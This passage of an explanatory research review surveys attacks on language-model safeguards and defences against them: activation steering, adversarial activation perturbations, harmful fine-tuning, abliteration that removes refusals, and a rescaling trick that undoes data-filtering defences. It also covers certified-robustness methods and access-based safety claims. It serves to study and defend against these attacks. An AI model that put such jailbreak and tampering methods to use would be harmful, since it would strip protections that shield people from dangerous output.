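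They tested the construction on GPT-2, giving the attacker control of every position. A program used gradient descent to find the input vectors one position at a time, taking about ten seconds per position. It succeeded on all 45 targets, made up of 20 sentences from 2025 *New York Times* articles, which GPT-2 could not have seen in training, and 25 strings of random words.

Such an attacker learns nothing from the output, because they already had to know the text. Jiang and Haghtalab accept that this makes the risk for language models moderate, and that the inputs may be hard to find even though they exist. The risk becomes more serious if the attacker forces only an opening such as "Sure, the answer is" and the model then supplies the rest. The theorem doesn't cover whether the model will do so, which depends on its training.

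### One theorem about vectors, another about text

Jiang and Haghtalab call transformers surjective, and Mishra and colleagues call steered activations non-surjective. The two results don't contradict each other because they are about different sets of inputs.

Suppose the one-number model has a vocabulary of three tokens, with embeddings at 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5. The developer's new layer turns these into 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5. The layer can output any number if its input can be any number. For example, it outputs 2.4 when the input is 4.4. But no token has an embedding at 4.4, so the layer can't output 2.4 if its input has to be a token's embedding. It can then output only the three numbers above. A real model has far more possible prompts, but still a finite number.

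So some choice of input vectors always reproduces a steered state exactly, but almost surely no text does. Akar's searches are consistent with this, since arbitrary input vectors came closer to the steered activations than any text did.

Jiang and Haghtalab's broader conclusion, that safety training can't in theory prevent harmful output, therefore holds only for attackers who can set the input vectors. It doesn't rule out a future model that is safe on all text.

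### How much output a few vectors control

The theorem guarantees that suitable vectors exist if the attacker controls every position. Fort (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, measured how much an attacker can do by controlling only a few positions. The attacker perturbs the activations of only the first few tokens of a context, just after the embedding step, to try to make the model continue with a particular string of randomly chosen tokens.

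The longest string the attacker could dictate grew in proportion to the number of activations they controlled:

> t = κa

Here a is the number of controlled activations, t is the number of output tokens, and κ is a constant that Fort estimated for each model. In the 1.4-billion-weight Pythia model, controlling one activation was enough to control about 124 output tokens, and controlling eight was enough for about 910.

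| Model | Numbers per activation | Output tokens per controlled activation (κ) | Input bits per output bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 512 | 24 | 22 |
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 36 | 22 |
| Pythia 410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 25 |
| Phi-1 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 43 | 49 |

The last column compares how much information the attacker puts in with how much they get out. An activation in Pythia 1.4B has 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, so 128 tokens take about 2,000 bits. The attacker therefore puts in about 16 bits for each bit of output. This ratio stays between 15 and 25 across the Pythia models, though the largest has 40 times as many weights as the smallest.

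Fort also tried replacing tokens in the 70-million-weight model. It took about eight input tokens to force one output token, which makes a controlled activation about 200 times as powerful as a controlled token. But the token attack needed fewer input bits for each output bit, about 8 compared with 22 for the activation attack. So activation attacks seem to be strong mostly because they control so many numbers. If so, wider models will tend to give an attacker more control per activation, as most of the Pythia results suggest.

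These figures somewhat overstate the attacker's control. Fort measured success as the share of target tokens that came out right and took t as the target length at which that share falls to 50%, so the attacker can control fewer than t tokens without error. The models were also small, and the experiments didn't test getting past refusals. But the attack avoids the theorem's main limitation, because the attacker changes activations only at the start of the context, not where the answer appears. In the smallest model, the attack worked just as well with up to about 100 tokens between the changed activations and the target.

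A claim that a model behaves acceptably under every activation is therefore false for any transformer of this design that can express something harmful, even one that refuses every typed request. The claim is also useless for comparing these models, since it is false for all of them. Fort's attacks had no explicit limit on size. In one example, changing 25 of the 1,024 numbers in a single activation, some by as much as 8, made a model continue "1 + 2 =" with "turtle". A guarantee can be true only if it excludes sufficiently large changes.

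### Guarantees within a stated distance

One way to exclude them is to state a distance. A certified radius for an activation h is a number r for which someone has proved that

> the behaviour at h + δ is acceptable for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r

The true radius is the distance at which failures begin. In the one-number example, the state 1.4 has a true radius of 0.6. A conservative proof might certify a radius of only 0.4. The steering attack that adds 1.0 shows only that the true radius is less than 1.0. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) reports its results this way, with the certified radius as a lower bound on the true radius and the size of the smallest successful attack as an upper bound.

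Certificates measure the size of the change, ‖δ‖, in different ways. Some limit its Euclidean length. Others let every number in the activation move by up to r at once, which allows a much longer change. For an activation with 768 numbers, moving each by r gives a change of length √768 × r, or about 28r.

At the last layer, the radius takes one line of arithmetic. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, gives the formula for a model without a final normalisation, where a token's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. Suppose the activation is (2, 1, 1), and the score of a refusing token minus the score of a complying token is

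> 1 × (first number) + 2 × (second number) − 1 × (third number)

The refusing token leads by 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. If each number in the activation can move by up to r, the worst change lowers the first two and raises the third, which cuts the lead by (1 + 2 + 1)r = 4r. Refusal therefore stays ahead for any r below 0.75. At r = 0.75, the activation can become (1.25, 0.25, 1.75), and the two tokens tie.

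Guarantees are harder to prove for earlier layers because a change to the activations there passes through later attention and feed-forward networks before it reaches the output. The two main methods for handling this are bound propagation and randomised smoothing.

Bound propagation calculates, layer by layer, limits that the activations can't exceed. The simplest version keeps a lowest and highest value for each number. These limits are always valid, but they can be very loose. Suppose a number lies between 1.3 and 1.5, and a later step subtracts it from a copy of itself. The result is always zero, but the limits give a range from −0.2 to 0.2 because the calculation doesn't record that the two copies are equal. Better methods, such as CROWN, keep linear formulas instead of plain ranges, but they still lose some of these connections. According to *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, bound propagation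 may fail to certify a true claim but never certifies a false one.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) shows why attention is particularly hard to certify. An attention head sets its weights by multiplying a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can attend to. If the query and keys can all vary within boxes, finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even with two tokens, meaning that no efficient method is known or expected. If the query is fixed, an efficient exact method exists. Ataei's certificate for the general case has an error that shrinks with the square of the radius, and on GPT-2's attention heads it was typically four to twenty times tighter than CROWN. Without a limit on the error, a small certified radius could mean either that the model is fragile or that the proof is loose. But these certificates cover only single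 heads, and a safety claim must cover the whole network.

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network. It runs the model many times with random Gaussian noise added to the input and takes the most common answer. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) gives the standard radius within which that answer can't change:

> R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

σ is the size of the noise, and p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most common answer and the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.5 and the noisy model refuses 90% of the time and complies 10% of the time, R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. If it refuses 99% of the time, R rises to 1.16.

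The guarantee covers the majority answer of the noisy model, so the developer has to deploy that version instead of the original. The model usually needs training with noise to do well. Estimating the probabilities also takes a lot of computing for one chatbot answer, because it requires sampling tens to hundreds of thousands of runs per input, according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025).

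### What the certificates have reached

The largest language model with a certificate from input to output seems to be GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, about 1/65 as many as the 8-billion-weight Llama. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) let every number in every token's embedding move by up to r and tried to prove that the most likely next token would stay the same. They tested 50 short inputs at each radius r. The attack column shows how many inputs kept the same next token when a program searched for a change that would alter it.

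| Radius r | Certified | Survived the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 98% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 96% |
| 0.002 | 40% | 90% |

Even these small radii aren't fully proved. The method approximates the network as linear near the input and has to allow for the error in that approximation. Zhang and colleagues estimate part of the error from sampled changes and double the estimate for safety. They also have a formula for a strict limit on that part of the error. On a small artificial model, the sampled estimate was never more than 1.33% of the strict limit, so using the limit instead would presumably make the radii much smaller. They searched for attacks and found no case in which a certificate was wrong.

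The method is also slow. On the 355-million-weight version of GPT-2, checking which token the second layer's attention heads attend to most took about 45 minutes per input. The method certified 41% of cases, while a search for attacks failed to break 91%.

Somani reached a larger radius by changing the model. Somani started with a model of GPT-2's size whose attention and activation functions were chosen to make proofs easier, then removed the normalisation and replaced some attention heads with short programs. The smallest certified radius over 1,280 prompts was 0.015 per number. But it applies at the last layer, to a three-part circuit cut out of the model, and covers only the choice between a single and a double closing quotation mark. Without normalisation, the model is also outside the scope of Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem.

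Researchers have tested safety claims more directly for guardrail classifiers, which are separate programs that flag harmful prompts. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) fitted boxes around the final-layer activations of known harmful prompts and tested whether a classifier flags everything inside. For all three architectures, an exact solver found points in the boxes that the classifier did not flag. Some of the known harmful prompts also scored well below the threshold, so some of these failures occur at points that real text produces.

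A developer can also measure distance by the number of words changed. Gaussian noise can't be added to a word, so these methods change or delete tokens at random. The radius is the largest number of substitutions guaranteed not to change the answer. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certified a harm detector built on GPT-4o for an average of 2.02 substitutions on a standard set of harmful requests. That is fairly close to the best possible, since changing a few words can make a harmful request harmless. But most jailbreaks change far more than two words, and the certificate doesn't cover added text of arbitrary length.

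Other text certificates depend on assumptions about the attack. SmoothLLM, an early example, assumes that a jailbreak stops working entirely once a certain number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that success rates fall gradually instead, and it offers a guarantee that holds only with a stated probability.

### Is any radius large enough to include steering?

If a steering vector makes a model comply with a harmful request, the true radius for that request is smaller than the vector's length. A certificate that covered the vector would be false, so better proofs can't help. The model would have to change so that it refuses even with the vector added. Training has not achieved this so far, even when it included perturbed activations.

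The existing certified radii are also tiny compared with steering vectors. Moving each of GPT-2's 768 numbers by 0.002 gives a change of length 0.055 per token. In the much smaller BERT-tiny, Zhang and colleagues calculate that radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3% to 7% of the smallest change that turns one token into another, so the certificates don't cover even a one-token change. The steering vectors that worked for Shih and colleagues were at least 26 times as long as a natural change between tasks. The models, layers and measures all differ, but if the smallest change between tokens were about the same size as a change between tasks, the steering vectors would be several hundred times as long as the certified radii.

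Distances are easier to compare as a fraction of the activation's length. *Steerable by Design* (2026) reports that typical lengths differed by a factor of more than 500 between the models it tested, so a push of length 10 might be very large for one model and negligible for another. Its attacks used pushes of up to twice the typical length, and even the random vectors used by Korznikov and colleagues were at least half as long as the activation.

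Randomised smoothing would struggle to certify a push even half as long as the activation. If 100,000 noisy runs all give the same answer, the developer can be 95% confident that p_A, the probability of that answer under noise, is at least 99.997%, and the certified radius is about 4σ. But noise of size σ in each of 4,096 numbers has a total length of about 64σ. To certify that push, the model would have to keep answering sensibly under noise eight times as long as the activation, and it's hard to see how any information about the prompt would survive.

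A guarantee for a few chosen directions would be less demanding. If the noise lies only along the refusal direction, its typical length is about σ instead of 64σ, and the model might still work. The guarantee would protect against one known attack but leave thousands of other directions uncovered. It would also require a model that keeps refusing when someone shifts its activations along the refusal direction, which most of the models in these experiments don't.

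Jiang and Haghtalab's argument implies a limit on how large training could make the true radius. The layers above the attacked one can move the vector at each position by at most some fixed distance C, so any input to those layers that leads to a given harmful final state lies within C of that state at every position. If the attacker can change all the positions, the true radius at a position therefore can't exceed C plus the distance from the ordinary activation to the harmful final state. Training can raise this limit by increasing C or moving the harmful states further away, but it can't make the radius infinite.

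For GPT-2 at a radius of 0.002, the certificates cover 40% of inputs and the attack broke 10%, which leaves half undecided. For models the size that companies deploy, developers have only the upper limit, which is the smallest push known to break a refusal.

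## Setting the scope by access to prompts, fine-tuning or weights

Few attackers can change a model's activations as much as they like. Most users of a commercial model can only prompt it, some customers can also fine-tune it, and steering its activations freely usually requires a copy of the weights. On the third view of scope, the developer therefore makes a separate safety claim for each kind of access, covering only the states that someone with that access can induce.

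Mishra and colleagues argue for this view, so they want vulnerability to prompts and to steering reported separately. They agree that steering is a danger when an attacker can access the activations, but they object to counting a steering failure against a service that accepts only text.

Limiting a claim to text makes it easier to satisfy, but hardly easier to prove, since nobody can check every prompt.

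### What each kind of access allows

| Access | What the attacker can change | States the attacker can induce |
|---|---|---|
| Text interface | The prompt, and sometimes the opening words of the reply | Text-reachable states of the original model |
| Fine-tuning interface | The prompt and the training data, within the provider's limits | States that text produces in any model the provider's training can yield |
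| Open weights | The prompt, the activations and the weights | Any vector, in the original model or an altered one |
| Stolen weights | The same as with open weights | The same, for the thief and anyone who gets a copy |

A provider that offers fine-tuning keeps the weights on its own computers, so it can screen the training data, limit the number of training steps, test the finished model and refuse to run it. These measures are useful but imperfect. Hossain and colleagues describe attacks that mix a little harmful data into a harmless set, or that hide the harmful behaviour behind a trigger so that the data passes moderation. With open weights, the developer can't take any of these measures, and the only safeguards left are those already in the weights.

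### Why fine-tuning is different from steering

If θ stands for the weights, F for the layers up to the chosen state and G for the layers after it, the model computes

> state = F_θ(prompt), behaviour = G_θ(state)

A claim over all activations is that G_θ turns every possible state into acceptable behaviour. If true, this claim would cover steering, which changes the state but not G_θ. Fine-tuning replaces θ with new weights θ′, which changes both functions, so the original claim does not apply to G_θ′.

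Suppose, in the one-number example, that the developer has somehow made the model safe in every state. An attacker who retrains only the lower layers can move an ordinary prompt's state from 0.9 to 2.4, but the upper layers still turn 2.4 into acceptable behaviour. An attacker who retrains the upper layers can make 0.9 itself unsafe. An ordinary prompt in its usual state then gets a harmful answer, even though the original model is still safe in every state.

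A claim that covers fine-tuning therefore has to range over weights as well:

> For every θ′ that the attacker can reach within a budget B, and for every prompt, the behaviour is acceptable.

The claim must limit the attacker's budget. Otherwise, an attacker could overwrite the weights with those of any harmful model of the same design, and the claim would be false for every open model. Researchers therefore measure tamper resistance by the training steps, tokens or money an attack requires.

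An attacker can also build steering into the weights. The usual method, abliteration, edits weight matrices so that the part of the activation along the refusal direction no longer affects their output. Anyone who prompts the edited model then gets the effect of steering without having to modify activations. The proof that no prompt reproduces a steered state doesn't cover this attack, because it compares prompts and steering in a model with fixed weights.

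### How little fine-tuning it takes

Che and colleagues recount that Qi and colleagues jailbroke GPT-3.5 in 2023 by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples. OpenAI had not published the model's weights, so this failure occurred at the second level of access in the table.

Che and colleagues later used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples to attack models that had unlearned hazardous biology. They could recover more than 30 percentage points on the biology test for every unlearning method that left the model useful. A single step on 64 examples recovered more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

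The tampering attack resistance (TAR) method held up best. It simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the model stays safe afterwards. Only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised the TAR model's score by more than 10 points. But the model could barely write, scoring 1.2 out of 10 on a test of long answers, compared with 7.8 for the original model, so it was of little use to attackers or anyone else.

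Qi and colleagues reached a similar verdict in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and damaged fluency and unrelated abilities, according to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025).

Defences tend to look less durable when outside researchers test them. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best result in tests by other researchers was several hundred. One reason is that fine-tuning has many settings, such as the learning rate and the training algorithm, and a defence that holds under the settings its inventors tried may fail under others.

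For *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues tested nine attacks on 21 models, running 40 trials for each pairing to find effective attack settings. Five of the models used published defences, including TAR and latent adversarial training. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it complied with a harmful request and how specific and convincing it was. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a knowledge test. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that made it most harmful. TAR lowered the highest harmfulness score by 0.12, but it cut the knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack.

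Fine-tuning was also generally more harmful than perturbing embeddings, which had comparatively mild effects on models with 7 or 8 billion weights. A developer of open weights who tested only embedding perturbations would have underestimated the risk. Larger models were no safer in a preliminary test, where fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples brought a Llama model with 70 billion weights to 0.93.

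Some defences worked against a deliberately weak attack of at most 64 steps, with harmful examples making up 2% of the data. With tuned settings, a defence called Booster cut one Qwen model's score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, though it helped a Llama model much less. Against the full attack, no setting brought any model below 0.82. This is a good reason to set the scope by access, because a provider can limit steps and screen data, but someone who has downloaded the weights faces no such limits. Booster might therefore be worth having behind a fine-tuning interface.

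### Defences against people who hold the weights

Someone with the weights can also choose an attack that the defence wasn't designed for. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) attacked TAR and SEAM without fine-tuning. SEAM is a defence that makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. On one set of requests, abliteration raised the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 73% for a Llama model with SEAM, and from 5% to 26% with TAR.

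In these rates, a request counts as broken if any of 96 combinations of layer and strength worked on it. This search matters less than one might expect for SEAM, since a single combination chosen beforehand using other requests still succeeded 58% of the time. Kuo and colleagues then added abliteration to the training, but this lowered abliteration's success by only 10% to 20%.

A more promising method from 2026 resembles latent adversarial training but perturbs the weights. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces it under the name PATCHER. The developer runs many steps of simulated harmful fine-tuning and records the total change in the weights, δ. The developer then trains the model to give safe answers both with and without that change:

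> loss = α × L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L(θ)

Here L is the loss on safe answers, and α sets how much the attacked version counts. Simulating a new attack before every update would take too much compute, so PATCHER reuses δ for several updates before computing a new one.

PATCHER was tested mainly on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, which was fine-tuned on three harmful datasets and evaluated on three sets of requests. It had the lowest attack success rate in all nine comparisons, but its rates ranged from 16% to 71%. On one set of requests, it cut the rate from 56% to 18% after fine-tuning on one dataset, but only from 76% to 71% after fine-tuning on another. PATCHER also made the model harder to jailbreak with prompts, which fits the earlier evidence that training against tampering can protect against prompt attacks.

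*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) says that BECON, another recent defence, slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. Under the strongest attacks, models defended with TAR and a third method ended up about as harmful as those defended with BECON. For open weights, training against fine-tuning has at best slowed attackers down.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights, where an attacker can get at it, for example with a steering vector. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning that knowledge. This protects against steering because a steering vector can't easily supply what the model never learned.

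O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text on hazardous biology. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology papers, more than ten times as much as the existing defences used for comparison. Fine-tuning on harmless text didn't give them the missing knowledge, but it quickly defeated a defence applied after training.

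Even so, O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a large number. Their attack took about 17 hours on two H200 processors, which would cost about $170 at $5 per processor-hour, the price used in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) estimates that thousands of steps cost perhaps tens of dollars.

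Good data may cost much more than computing. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the biology dataset they used and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make, and that data on real weapons could be harder to get. An attacker who needed the papers but not the questions might pay less.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on the biology questions. Adding a defence that scrambles the model's processing of such passages prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

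In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) question whether the filtering made the models resistant. Attention multiplies a query by a key, so an attacker can multiply all the query weights by 8 and divide all the key weights by 8 without changing the model's answers. For example, a query of 6 and a key of 2 give 12, and so do a query of 48 and a key of 0.25. But fine-tuning has a different effect after the rescaling, because raising the key by 0.1 now adds 4.8 to the product instead of 0.6.

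They rescaled O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model this way, fine-tuned it for 293 steps on a biology test, and compared it with the unfiltered model.

| Model | Accuracy on the questions used for training | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered and rescaled | 69.3% | 54.0% |

The rescaling takes one pass over part of the weights and needs no data. It removed the whole difference on the training questions and more than half of it on the others. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance after accounting for this rescaling.

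That goes further than the table supports. The rescaled model still did 6 points worse on new questions, although with three runs per model this could be chance. The unfiltered model also wasn't rescaled, and rescaling might speed up its learning too. The attack was much shorter than O'Brien and colleagues' and used plain gradient descent, and other training algorithms may respond differently to rescaling. But Rosati and colleagues also prove, by constructing an example, that a model can contain no information about the forbidden answers and yet learn them in a single step. So a developer can't certify tamper resistance just by showing that the knowledge is absent.

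Developers can also work against the knowledge while the model is learning everything else. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data and used some of them in reverse. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one. For models with about a billion weights, the figures were

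- 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone;
- 0.15 million after filtering and then unlearning;
- 0.23 million after removing individual medical tokens instead of whole documents;
- 2.09 million with DETER.

DETER's advantage over filtering grew from 3-fold in the smallest model to 20-fold in the largest, with little loss of general ability, though performance in biology fell somewhat. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also reports that filtering improves relative to unlearning as models grow. These trends are good, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's training data. Medicine is also only a proxy for weapons here, and the largest model is tiny by current standards.

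### Assuming that the safeguards fail

A developer who expects attackers to remove a model's refusals can estimate how much harm the model could do without them. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who had technical expertise, a training system as good as OpenAI's and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

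The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals to nearly 0% without reducing its general abilities. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data. It improved considerably, but it beat o3, OpenAI's closed model, on only one of the company's own tests, by one point. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles, but it improved little. It usually failed for general reasons, such as poor use of time and tools, and neither it nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

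OpenAI had classed o3 as below its "High" risk level in both areas. Its internal safety group reached the same conclusion about the fine-tuned model, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The case for releasing the weights therefore depended on what the model couldn't do, even when experts worked with it, and no longer on its refusals.

Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with open models from other developers and found that one of these usually did about as well on biology. They admit that they didn't fine-tune the other models, and that doing so could make those models more dangerous than they looked. They warn that a series of small steps, each acceptable compared with the last release, could still make open models dangerous.

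This kind of claim needs a date, because the weights of gpt-oss will stay the same while attackers get better data, tools and training methods. Wallace and colleagues used simple tools, and suggest that further training on the documents OpenAI had filtered out might have made the model more capable. The filtering roughly halved several biology datasets, but it may have made little difference, because gpt-oss did about as well on biology as a similar model trained without it.

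### When access changes

A guarantee that covers only text inputs is enough only while nobody else has the weights. If the weights leak, the guarantee may still hold for prompts, but it no longer covers everything attackers can do. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online.

If thieves had a 2% chance of getting a model's weights each year, the risk would add up to nearly 10% over five years. Nobody outside the companies can estimate the real figure well. Che and colleagues cite *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND that lists 38 ways to attack the systems that hold weights. It also describes five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand the best-resourced operations of the most capable states.

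Some developers base their security measures on what a model can do. O'Brien and colleagues note that Anthropic activated its third level of safety protocols for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, which include measures to make the weights harder to steal. But we can't tell how often attempted thefts would fail just from knowing that a company follows such protocols.

A planned release is easier to handle because the developer knows when access will change. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.AI, 2026) describes how Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners first tested it in controlled settings, then more people could use it through an online service, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The order matters because a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can't withdraw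 them afterwards.

Attackers can also pass access on to one another. Concordia AI and Z.AI distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and attackers with resources comparable to a developer's. A professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for ordinary users to download and run. A guarantee for open weights therefore can't rely on most users lacking the skill to fine-tune.

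The possibility that the weights will be stolen weakens the case for ignoring tampering with a closed model. The developer can still keep its safety claim about prompts separate, and doesn't have to fix every failure that steering or fine-tuning reveals. But if it measures how easily the safeguards can be removed only after a theft, it will be too late to change the stolen copy.

### What frameworks and rules ask

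Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend that developers of open-weight models simulate fine-tuning and other tampering before release, and judge the model by the most a well-resourced attacker could get it to do. They would set the threshold for dangerous abilities lower than for a closed model, because the developer can no longer monitor users or cut off their access. They also recommend new tests whenever the release method changes, which any safety claim tied to access requires.

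Developers have rarely reported testing open-weight models with fine-tuning attacks before release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identifies only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had done so.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, has a safety and security chapter for the most capable models. Developers who sign that chapter agree to make their safeguards sufficiently robust to attacks such as fine-tuning and jailbreaks, taking into account how they release the model. They also agree to protect the weights against theft by insiders and outsiders. This second commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, and it ends when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.
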